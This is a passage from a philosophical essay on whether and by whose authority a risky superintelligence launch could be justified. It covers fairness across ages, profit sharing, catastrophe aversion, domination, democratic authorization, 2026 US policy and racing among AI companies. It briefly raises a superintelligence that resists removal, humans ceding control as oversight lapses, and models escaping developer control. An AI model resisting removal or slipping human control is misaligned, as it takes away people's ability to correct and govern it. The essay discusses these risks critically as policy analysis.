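Even for someone who accepts the full-cup view, this answer changes if a successful launch would improve life enough. If life after a successful launch were more than about 2% better, waiting and then launching would be better for the child than never launching. If it were more than twice as good, launching now would be better for her than waiting, because waiting would mean spending ten of her 60 years in a much worse world.

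Bostrom replies that people who hold the full-cup view are confusing age with the things that come with it. Old age now often means illness, pain, loneliness and few prospects, so extra years may understandably seem less valuable. But if people over 70 were healthy again and had healthy friends around them, it would be strange for their lives to lose value just because of their birth dates. He seems right, since a woman of 75 with the body of a 25-year-old and plenty of plans would lose a great deal by dying.

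Another reason to favor the young is that, as many people think, everyone should have a fair chance to reach an ordinary old age before anyone gets much more. Accepting this doesn't require thinking that old people's lives have little value. Bostrom distinguishes this "fair innings" view from his full-cup view and notes that a fair share would grow if it became normal to live to 500. For now, though, 85 years is more than most people get, and the ten-year-old has had very few. She could reasonably object to having to risk her first 70 years to give someone else a second 70.

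### Who keeps the profits

The priority argument also fails if the treatments don't reach the people it is meant to help. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might get disproportionate "profits and glory", but his paper doesn't examine these questions.

Suppose everyone gets the treatments, but the company's owners keep all the profits. Compared with never launching, everyone still gains. But people can also compare this launch with one that carries the same risk and shares the profits more widely. A poor woman who faces the same 10% risk of death as the owners has a good reason to reject a principle that lets them keep all the profits. The owners can object to sharing, but losing part of several billion dollars is a much weaker complaint than remaining poor.

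The owners could reply that nobody would have invested without the hope of large profits. This is a fair reason to let them keep some of the money, since they risked their savings. But everyone else's lives were put at risk without their consent, and it would be odd if only the investors were entitled to a return.

Sharing the profits would matter most to the poor. If $8 trillion in profits were divided equally among eight billion people, each would get $1,000. That would mean little to most Americans, but it would be more than a year's income for someone living on $2 a day. Access to the treatments would still matter far more than the money.

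Unequal profits also give developers more reason to take a reckless gamble, even though they would die too if it failed. If the launch succeeds, they will become rich and famous as well as long-lived. Bostrom lists profit, glory and influence among the personal reasons someone might have for wanting superintelligence sooner. A developer's willingness to take the risk is therefore not good evidence that people with less to gain should accept it.

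### Dying together or separately

A launch seems fair in one respect, since everyone runs the same risk of being killed by it. But equalizing risk can conflict with another common aim, avoiding many deaths at once.

Suppose 100 people each face a 1% risk of death. The risk might be shared, as when they all board one plane, or separate, as when each drives a different car. In both cases, each person's prospects are the same and one person dies on average. But with the shared risk, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that all 100 do. With separate risks, the chance that all 100 die is negligible, but there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that more do.

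In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that a preference for equal risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes, which in this research means any bunching of deaths. For example, if one person is sure to die and another is sure to live, exactly one of them dies. If we make their risks equal by giving each an independent 50% chance of death, there is a 25% chance that neither dies, but also a 25% chance that both do, which was impossible before.

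Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that Keeney's result assumes the risks are independent. If one coin toss decided which of the two people dies, each would have a 50% risk, but they could never both die. Bernard and colleagues also consider a case where one person starts with a 50% risk and the other with an independent 25% risk, so the chance that both die is 12.5%. If each person's risk becomes 37.5%, the chance that both die could fall to zero, stay the same or rise to 37.5%, depending on how the two risks are linked.

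A launch links people's fates as closely as possible, because either everyone dies or nobody does. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* distinguishes equality in the risks people face beforehand from equality in who actually dies. A launch is perfectly equal in both senses, but for that level of individual risk, it also has the highest possible chance of killing everyone. Waiting ten years is less equal, since most of the people who die in that time will be old or sick, but everyone dying is much less likely. This counts against relying on equality alone to justify a launch. Reducing a 10% risk to everyone to a 10% risk to half the population would make the risk less equal, but it would obviously be better.

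It is less obvious that people should mind deaths coming all at once. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) recall an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four has to fly, and one of four planes has a hidden defect. Schelling thought they should all take the same plane, because each person's risk is the same either way and flying together almost removes the chance that some will have to mourn the others. The American president and vice president, by contrast, avoid flying together so that one can govern if the other dies.

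Survey results are mixed. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, an early test of Keeney's question, found that most people were averse to catastrophe. But of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, only three show this aversion, while 13 show that people accept the risk in which deaths are more concentrated. The wording of a question can also reverse people's answers. In a well-known experiment about a disease threatening 600 people, 78% chose a gamble over a certain number of deaths when the options were described in terms of deaths. When the same options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain result.

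Most of these studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are poor evidence about extinction. A disaster that kills 1,000 people leaves billions of others to care for the injured, rebuild and remember the dead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would deal with the second danger first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. If that is right, losing everyone would be even worse per death.

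Contractualism counts only personal complaints, so a contractualist can't object to bunching just because the total loss would be so large. But people can have personal reasons to mind it. Someone who dies in an ordinary accident can hope that her children will grow up and others will continue her work, while someone who dies in a failed launch loses that too. Schelling's family would rather die together than leave one child alone, but most parents would want that child to survive. For anyone who feels this way, a 10% risk of dying with everyone else is worse than a 10% risk of dying alone, which strengthens her complaint against the launch.

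## Who could authorize the gamble

Suppose two villages each lie below a dam with the same small chance of bursting. One dam's owner decides alone how much water to hold back, and nobody can make him explain himself. The other owner has to lower the water whenever the villagers tell him to. Both villages face the same risk, but people in the first have a complaint that people in the second don't, because they live at the owner's mercy.

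The actor in the launch example is like the first owner. Even if he had good answers for the ten-year-old and the 85-year-old, people could still ask why the choice was his. He would need an *authorization*, which is permission, from someone entitled to give it, to act on behalf of others.

### Living at someone else's mercy

Republican philosophers (unrelated to the American party) would say that the first owner dominates the villagers. You are *dominated* when someone else has the power to interfere with you at will and you have no control over that power. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is unfree because the master could.

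Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, apply this idea to risk. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tires of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. A couple whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test". According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, a risk like this is dominating when the people exposed to it can't easily escape it and have no similar power over whoever imposes it, and when whoever imposes it can do so at will and with impunity.

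An AI company preparing a launch would fit this description better than Google did. Nobody could move away from the risk, as a family in Chandler could, and no court would be left to punish the company if the launch failed. Häggström, who is 58, writes that Dario Amodei has more influence than almost anyone else on whether he lives to 65. That would be an uncomfortable position for Häggström however careful Amodei was.

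One objection is that this account makes almost everything domination, including throwing a frisbee in a park without asking the people nearby. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that everyday risks may involve a little domination, but that their benefits often outweigh it. The actor could give the same reply, because centuries of extra life are a much larger benefit than a game of frisbee. But the benefit comes from the technology, not from the actor's freedom to decide alone. If he could give the people at risk some control and still launch with their approval, the benefit can't excuse denying them that control.

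Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish between those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. A passenger in a robotaxi depends on the developer but isn't dominated, because she chose the ride and the developer answers to her, whereas a pedestrian on the same street made no such choice. Douglas and colleagues think dependence doesn't have to become domination if effective rules, known to everyone, limit what the decision-maker may do, or if the people exposed have told the decision-maker to act for them and can hold it to account.

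These remedies don't inherently favor caution. A government that could forbid a launch on a whim would have the same kind of power over dying people who wanted the treatments. Domination also doesn't explain what is wrong with endangering small children, because the theory concerns relations between adults. About two billion of the people exposed are under 15, and the youngest of them need protection more than a say in the decision.

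The republican argument also applies to a launch that succeeds. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. A dog with a kind owner may go anywhere in the house, but only as long as the owner allows it. People couldn't vote out a superintelligence that resisted removal, the way citizens can vote out a government, so they would be unfree under it even if it always treated them well.

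Its designers might try to make it incapable of ever wanting to harm anyone. If they succeeded, people wouldn't seem to be at its mercy. But the designers would have to fix its idea of human interests in advance, and if they got that wrong, people might be unable to correct the mistake.

People could also give up control voluntarily. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or beats the median human at every cognitive task. They expect that if AGI governed better than people do, people would be strongly tempted to let it make the rules, then enforce them, and finally choose society's priorities. They doubt that human oversight would prevent this, because people who supervise automated systems tend to stop paying attention.

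Some people would gladly accept this in exchange for 1,400 healthy years. But whoever authorizes a launch may also be permanently deciding who governs. An elected parliament can usually repeal its predecessor's laws, but it might not be able to reverse this decision.

### A company

A company, a national government, a group of states and the world's people could each claim the authority to permit a launch. Four tests help to compare them: whether they represent the people at risk, know enough to decide, can be held to account, and can stop the launch.

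At present the choice belongs mostly to companies. They know their models best and can decide not to launch them, but they represent almost nobody. Lazar and Pascal argue that a board of directors can't stand in for the societies that AGI would transform, however well-intentioned its members are. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) similarly objects that a few private firms are writing the rules for people who have "no exit and no voice".

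Companies have tried to bring in outsiders. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, described one attempt. Google appointed nine independent people to an ethics board that had no legal power to block anything. Critics objected to one member's conservative views, several people left, and the board collapsed within about a week. If opposition to one American conservative could destroy it, a board that reflected the views of the world's eight billion people would have had little chance of surviving.

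A board with real power may not do much better. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose formal duty was to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Lazar and Pascal take this as evidence that when investors put tens of billions of dollars into a company, their financial interests end up determining what it does.

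Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that asks the public how its chatbot should discuss politics still chooses what to ask and can ignore the replies. The public has had no chance to say whether the company should build AGI. They think safeguards are necessary but not enough, and that democracies must also decide whether they want AGI. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can choose to slow or stop a technology.

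### A national government

An elected government does better on most of the tests. It can require companies to hand over information, hire its own experts, and send inspectors or police. Voters can remove it from office, provided they survive the gamble.

But a government represents only its own citizens. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. In 2024 about 77 million Americans voted for the winning presidential candidate, roughly 1% of the people a launch would endanger. If the president approved a launch, the other 96% of the world would be in much the same position as if a company had approved it.

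Nuclear power has already raised this problem. Sweden built its Barsebäck plant about 20 kilometers from Copenhagen, and Denmark, which had decided against nuclear power for itself, spent years asking Sweden to close it. The last reactor shut down in 2005. Danes could not vote in Swedish elections, but their government could complain to Sweden's. Munthe (1997) makes a similar point about risks that Swedes and Danes choose together. He writes that they have only themselves to blame, but that citizens of the other Baltic states have an extra risk forced on them.

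The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires member countries to notify and consult their neighbors about projects likely to cause serious harm across a border, but it does not give those neighbors a veto. Consultation may be enough for a power station whose worst accident would leave most people in the neighboring country alive, but it is weak protection against a project that could kill them all.

Governments sometimes withhold permission before anyone has been hurt. In 2011 two teams with American funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while critics feared the virus could escape and start one. In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments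 likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists to pause similar work already under way.

The funding pause lasted until December 2017. During it, a federal advisory board held public meetings and considered a long study of the risks and benefits. Officials then set up a panel to review such experiments before funding them. They had treated a serious dispute among experts as reason enough to stop paying for the research, without requiring proof that it would cause a disaster.

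But the new panel approved two bird flu projects without telling the public, which found out from a journalist in 2019. The government didn't disclose who the reviewers were, so outsiders couldn't judge whether they had conflicts of interest. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous experiments of this kind and told officials to revise or replace the policy.

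The pauses also worked only because the government funded the research. Private and foreign laboratories could continue with their own money, and the 2025 order called for a separate plan for research without federal funding. The leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a government that wanted to stop a launch would need a legal power to forbid it.

### An agreement among states

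A treaty could represent far more people, depending on who signs. The United States and China lead in AI and together have about 22% of the world's population. If both approved a launch, nearly four-fifths of the people exposed would have had no part in the decision. It is also doubtful how far China's government can speak for its people, since they can't vote it out.

Including every country creates a different problem if each has one vote, as in the UN General Assembly. The least populous two-thirds of the Assembly's members contain less than a tenth of the world's people, so they could approve a launch by a two-thirds majority against the wishes of governments representing the rest. Requiring approval from governments that represent most of the world's people, as well as from most states, would prevent this.

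The closest precedent is probably the oversight of smallpox research. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are allowed to keep the live virus, and since 1999 a committee of the World Health Organization has reviewed proposals to do research with it. The states that would suffer from an escape have therefore had some say over work done in another country. It helps that there are only two known stocks and that both governments accept the arrangement. If one of them stopped cooperating, the WHO could not force it to comply.

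A group of states is also hard to hold to account. When a treaty goes wrong, each government can blame the others, and no voter can remove all of them. But states can be well informed if they share inspectors, and their agreement would have some chance of stopping a launch if the countries with the necessary computers joined and enforced it. It would still have a much weaker claim to represent the people exposed.

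### Asking the world

A world vote could show whether a launch had the solid majority that Häggström asks for, and it would represent more of the people exposed to the risk than any government does. But the voters wouldn't know much about the subject, and they would depend on someone else to explain the odds and carry out the result.

The results of a vote would also depend on who wrote the question. In the launch example, nearly everyone can expect to live longer if the launch happens now than if it never happens, but most people are young enough to do better still by waiting ten years. If people voted only according to their own expected years, a large majority would choose "now" over "never", and a large majority would also choose "in ten years" over "now". A company allowed to choose the question could ask only about "now or never" and truthfully say that the world had approved its launch,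 even though most people would have preferred to wait.

A citizens' assembly could deal with some of these problems. Its members are ordinary people chosen by lot, who hear from experts, discuss the question for weeks or months and can ask for other options. A random assembly of 1,000 people from around the world would have about 180 members from India and 40 from the United States. But the public can't vote members out, and the approval of 1,000 well-informed people isn't the consent of everyone else. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution on abortion, but the change was made only after voters approved it in a 2018 referendum.

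The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes combining these methods in three tiers, because she thinks there may be too little time for the best one:

- *A consultation by chatbot.* AI companies would use their own systems to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do. A draft could be ready within months, with results shown separately for each region.
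- *An online deliberation.* People would discuss the draft with each other in real time, helped by AI facilitators, and correct it.
- *Assemblies and referenda.* Countries would hold their own, and a global citizens' assembly would then confirm, change or replace the earlier text.

The first tier is more feasible than it sounds. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week, and OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026. But consulting people through chatbots would leave out those who don't use them, and the companies would be running a consultation about their own future. Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries. It found that the models often express more extreme values than the average person and tend to understate moral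 differences, so their summary of what humanity thinks could be badly skewed.

She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without consulting women, and that later generations corrected this instead of starting again. This is a reasonable defense of the draft principles she proposes, but it wouldn't justify a launch, because the people left out of that decision might not live to correct it.

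The result wouldn't be legally binding either. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which has gained influence over decades. She suggests that a country that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and computer chips. That might pressure a government, but a company about to launch could ignore the result unless some state was willing to enforce it. A world vote would have the same weakness. The public is the best source of permission, but governments would have to enforce a refusal.

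### What a majority may do to everyone else

Suppose the world held a fair vote, and two-thirds of the six billion people aged 15 or over chose to launch at a 10% risk of killing everyone. Two billion would have voted against it, and another two billion would have been too young to vote. The expected deaths would include 200 million people who voted against the launch and 200 million children.

Democracies sometimes force unwilling people to risk death. About 16 million Americans served in the armed forces during the Second World War, most of them as conscripts, and around 405,000 died. That is about 2.5%, slightly more than the risk of waiting ten years and then launching. Most people think a democracy may conscript soldiers when it is fighting for survival, so a majority may sometimes impose a risk of this size.

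But conscription has limits that a launch would not. Countries draft adults, not children, and generally don't draft people who live abroad and have no connection to the country. They also usually justify the draft by the need to resist an attack. Drafting people to gain a benefit, even a very large one, would be much harder to defend. Suppose a government drafted a million people to test a drug with a 10% chance of killing each of them and a 90% chance of letting them live for 1,400 years. Each would get the same bargain as in the launch example, but nearly everyone would object, even if most voters had approved.

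The government's supporters could say that aging is an attack too, and that it kills far more people than any army. That is a fair point about how bad aging is, but the government could look for volunteers to test its drug. A launch doesn't allow this because it tests the technology on everyone. The need to decide for everyone at once explains why a vote would be better than letting each person choose, but not why the people who want to take the risk should win.

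Majority rule is also easier to accept when the losers can try again. Someone who loses an election can campaign to reverse the result, but people who voted against a launch could not do so if it killed everyone. Many 85-year-olds who voted to launch and lost would also have no second chance, because they would die before the next vote. Even so, only a vote to wait could be reversed later, for everyone still alive.

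In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to open a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf. Just over half said no, and it has never operated. Few people would say that the opponents should have needed two-thirds of the vote, and it seems right to require more agreement to impose a danger than to refuse one. But Austrians lost only a building and some electricity by refusing, whereas refusing a launch could deprive people of centuries of life, so the case for requiring a large majority to approve a launch is weaker.

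Häggström doesn't say how large a solid majority would have to be. One way to set the figure is to include children, with their votes cast purely in their interest. Nearly all of them would do better if the actor waited. If the world's two billion children counted as votes for waiting, launching now would need more than four billion votes to win, which is over two-thirds of everyone aged 15 or over. The same reasoning would favor a launch if the only alternative were never to launch, because the children would gain from it too.

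Even a two-thirds majority might not be enough to authorize a 10% risk when waiting would lower it to 2%. A majority has a better claim to impose a danger when it has already looked for a safer way to get what it wants, and also when the minority shares in the benefit, as conscripts share in their country's survival. A vote to launch now would expose two billion people to five times the risk so that others didn't have to wait.

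### When the public should not have a veto

Masley, who describes his devotion to liberal democracy as almost religious, worries about where demands for public control of technology could lead. He distinguishes *pluralist* democracy, which lets people with very different values live together, from *homogenizing* democracy, in which the majority imposes its idea of a good life on everyone else. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on everything anyone wants to build. The Muslims would probably never get a mosque. Giving the town a veto would let the majority suppress a religion, even though it sounds democratic.

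Masley sees a similar impulse in campaigns against AI. He thinks it would be wrong to ban a product just because half of people hate it and only a quarter like it. City Journal reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, introduced a bill to let local communities veto data centers, which house the computers AI runs on. Masley thinks such a veto could easily become a way to punish people for using something their neighbors dislike.

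This is a good argument against giving the public a veto over every technology. But the mosque doesn't endanger the Catholics, who can stay away from it, whereas nobody could avoid a superintelligence. Masley accepts this. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbors can get nuclear weapons, and he worries that AI could impose existential risks "that citizens never signed up for".

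His distinction still matters for how the world should vote. Some people would oppose a launch because it might kill them, and others because they think it is unnatural to live for more than a century. Asking opponents whether they would still object if the launch could affect only those who chose it would help tell these groups apart. Those who would still object want to decide how long other people may live, and a pluralist has no reason to give them a veto.

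Pluralism is also a reason for the actor not to take the gamble. A successful launch would change how all people work, govern themselves and die, including those who like the world roughly as it is. If we worry about a town imposing its values on a few hundred Muslims, it would be strange not to worry about a company imposing its vision of the future on eight billion people.

### What permission a developer needs in 2026

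In October 2025 a large group of scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and once the project also had "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

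The two conditions complement each other, because scientists can't authorize a risk on the public's behalf and the public needs to hear from scientists to know what it is accepting. Together they are also stricter than consent alone. If every adult on Earth voted to launch at a 10% risk, the ban would remain because few scientists would call that safe, and someone dying of cancer might reasonably resent this.

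The Statement doesn't make clear who would decide that the conditions had been met, how much disagreement among scientists would be acceptable, or whether "public" means the whole world. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind it, released a poll of Americans at the same time. In the poll, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but people who want some regulation, or have no opinion, aren't necessarily against a race. Still, the poll gives no sign of strong public buy-in, even in the country with the leading AI companies.

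American law doesn't require either condition. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) argues that the arrangement has become a licensing system in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

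The government has shown that it can stop a release, at least for a few weeks. But when Conner wrote in October, it had not published the framework, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding the usual rulemaking and accountability. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order provides the basis for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. Both criticisms seem fair, because companies can't be sure what the government will forbid and the public doesn't know whether it will forbid anything. Rules that outsiders can't read do little to prevent domination by a company or the state.

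The government's power over *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, is also uncertain. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path to regulating them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is unclear whether the numbers that make up a model count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. This uncertainty matters for stopping a launch because a court can order a company to switch off its own computers but can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

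Anthropic has proposed a different arrangement in a draft bill that Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would test the models, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

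The death threshold is easy to meet, since a catastrophe would kill far more than 50 people. Showing that the risk is imminent would be harder, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government would have to show this in court. Suppose half the experts thought that a model had a 20% chance of killing everyone and the other half thought it was harmless. Nobody could develop it under the Statement, but under the draft the government would probably lose in court, and the company could release it.

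Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft AI bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wants in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has also said that it will rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

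Making the government go to court has some merit. Officials had just withdrawn two of Anthropic's models using a power that nobody designed for that purpose, and a judge who can review such orders protects companies from officials who act out of spite or favoritism. But a law could provide for a judge and still require the developer to convince the court that the model was safe enough, as drug companies have to convince a regulator before they sell a new medicine.

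No international body can give or refuse permission either. Landemore notes that the UN has only just begun to build its own system for governing AI worldwide. That system would need the power to refuse a launch, and the governments of the countries where the companies operate would have to agree to enforce the refusal.

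## Whether competition excuses going ahead

No world body can refuse a launch, so a developer that stops can't be sure that anyone else will. AI companies often defend themselves by arguing that rivals will build superintelligence anyway, so the world is safer if a careful company is among the builders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part because he believes superintelligence would arrive even without him.

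The competition defense is a lesser-evil justification, and it holds only if the rival will go ahead whatever the developer does. Taking part must also lower the overall risk, which is harder than running a safer project than the rival's. And an agreement to stop both projects must be out of reach, because it would prevent the same harm with less danger.

### When joining lowers the risk

Suppose a rival working alone would launch at a 20% risk of killing everyone. If a more careful company joined the race, each would be equally likely to launch first, and the first launch would settle the outcome. The careful company would launch at a 10% risk, but competition would make the rival hurry, raising its risk to 25%. The overall risk would be the average of the two, 17.5%. Joining would therefore lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points, which means 200 million fewer expected deaths.

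But the race might make both companies cut corners, so that the careful one launches at a 15% risk and its rival at 30%. The average risk is then 22.5%, and the careful company has added 200 million expected deaths by joining. Because it is half as dangerous as its rival, it could sincerely call itself the safest developer in the world even though its joining made things worse.

The result also depends on who is likely to win. With risks of 10% and 25%, joining lowers the risk only if the careful company has more than a one-in-three chance of launching first. With risks of 15% and 30%, it needs more than a two-in-three chance. If the chance that the rival would have given up without competition is more than 12.5%, joining raises the risk even in the favorable case.

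If all the conditions hold, this is a strong defense. Everyone's risk falls from 20% to 17.5%, including that of people who never consented to any launch, so none of them can complain that the careful company worsened their prospects. Some people would still refuse to take part. In an example from 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons. He can take a job developing them, or leave it to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. Williams doubted that George obviously ought to take the job. But even if George may refuse, it doesn't follow that accepting would be wrong.

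### The trap

Häggström accepts that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps explain what the companies do, but he denies that it excuses them. He compares them to players who always defect in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected. Each company's decision to race then gives the others a reason to race.

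The history of the companies supports him. As he recounts it, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each new company may have looked like an improvement to its founders, but they can't all be the most careful, and the result was four competing companies instead of one.

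The prisoner's dilemma may not be quite the right model, though. A company that wins the race by killing everyone gains nothing, so a developer who cared mostly about surviving would gladly slow down if assured that its rivals would too. Racing is better regardless of what rivals do only if the developer values profit or power enough to outweigh the extra danger.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the leading American companies would accept a slower race. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if necessary. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On September 12, Amodei published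 his essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours.

These statements weaken the defense for all four companies. If each would slow down when the others did, none can claim that the other three would go ahead regardless. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they wanted favorable regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. That is a good reason not to let him write the rules, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

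China is the harder case. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. He is probably right about what they want, but leaders of either country might still underestimate the danger.

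The size of the lead is also in dispute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which would need years to catch up, whereas America's research lead is only a few months. If so, the United States could slow its research and still stay ahead by using more AI. American companies would then have a much weaker excuse for going at full speed.

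### The unilateralist's curse

Adding developers adds danger even without competition. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers actors who want only the common good and can each take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one of them has to be too optimistic about it.

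Suppose five companies could each launch a system that is too dangerous to launch, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them launches. With ten companies, that chance would be 65%. So a developer that joins the race to be the careful one also adds another chance of a mistake.

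Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which would discourage actors from going ahead alone. If the five companies agreed to launch only when at least three of them judged the system safe, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 41% to about 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would reduce the chance further, but then one overly cautious company could block a safe launch.

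Real companies' mistakes wouldn't be independent, since their researchers read the same papers and run similar tests. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a bad launch would be 10% with or without a vote. Shared mistakes would therefore make the curse milder, with the chance of a bad launch below 41%, but voting would also protect people less.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, noting that they concede history doesn't clearly support it. Dissidents and inventors have often done good by ignoring what everyone around them thought, and a habit of conformity would have stopped some of them. But when they were wrong, other people could usually correct the mistake. The case for conformity is much stronger when one actor's mistake could kill everyone.

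### How a pause could make things worse

A developer who would like everyone to stop might still think that trying to make them stop would backfire. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits. For example, a pause could move the work underground or to less scrupulous developers, and an exemption for national security could move it into the military, where the public would see less of it. Countries that signed an agreement might also cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and end up in a conflict.

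Other risks of a pause concern timing. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap once it ended. The pause might also never end. Bostrom imagines that the people in charge are always neither very old nor very sick, so waiting a few more decades always suits them. When those decades have passed, new people have replaced them and have the same reason to wait.

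All of this could happen, but he doesn't say how likely any of it is, and some of the dangers have opposite remedies. Strict enforcement, for example, makes cheating harder but requires the powerful control apparatus that he fears could lead to a more totalitarian world. The list is more useful for designing a pause than for arguing against ever having one.

Bostrom himself seems to prefer that the leading developer use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the lead is only a few months, and it is unclear who has it. In the launch example, a company with a six-month lead could make only a small start on the ten years of safety work.

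### An agreement to stop

Longer delays would need an agreement between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a full draft treaty. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. It therefore proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to enforce a halt everywhere, possibly for decades.

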